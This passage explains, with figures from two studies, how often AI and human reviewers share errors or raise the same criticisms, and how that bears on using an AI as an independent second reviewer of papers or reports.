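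An AI could serve as the second reviewer without using any more human time, but its misses may not be independent of the first reviewer's either. Sonnet and Gemini both got the same 25% of Shi and colleagues' test questions wrong. An unassisted human and one of the models were both wrong on 21% to 22% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, each figure would have been about 12%. A person and an AI therefore made a slightly better pair than two AIs, but both pairs shared many errors.

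*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. It paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers.

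These percentages measure overlap in what reviewers reported, so they don't show how many errors both reviewers missed. They also depend on how many criticisms each review lists. If two people list nine criticisms each and share two, 2 of the 81 possible pairs match, or about 2.5%. If two AIs list four each and share two, 2 of 16 match, or 12.5%. The human reviews averaged about nine criticisms and the AI reviews, which were limited to five, averaged about four, so length probably explains part of the gap.

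Kim and colleagues also measured the share of criticisms in one human's review that other reviewers raised, which is easier to apply to a second reviewer. Another human raised 25.8% of them, one AI reviewer raised 27.1%, and three different AI reviewers together raised 46.3%. If the three had each found 27.1% independently, together they would have found about 61%. The additional AI reviewers added less than that, partly because some criticisms are harder for any reviewer to find.

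A person who sees the AI's verdict before judging may also start to share its errors, as the assisted raters in Shi and colleagues' study seem to have done. Keeping the human and AI reviews separate until both are finished should help preserve whatever independence they have.

Neither study tested second reviewers under time pressure. A tight limit would probably make two reviewers more likely to miss the same errors, since neither would have time to look things up. If two people have to share a short review, it may be better for one to check the figures and the other the citations than for both to skim the whole report.
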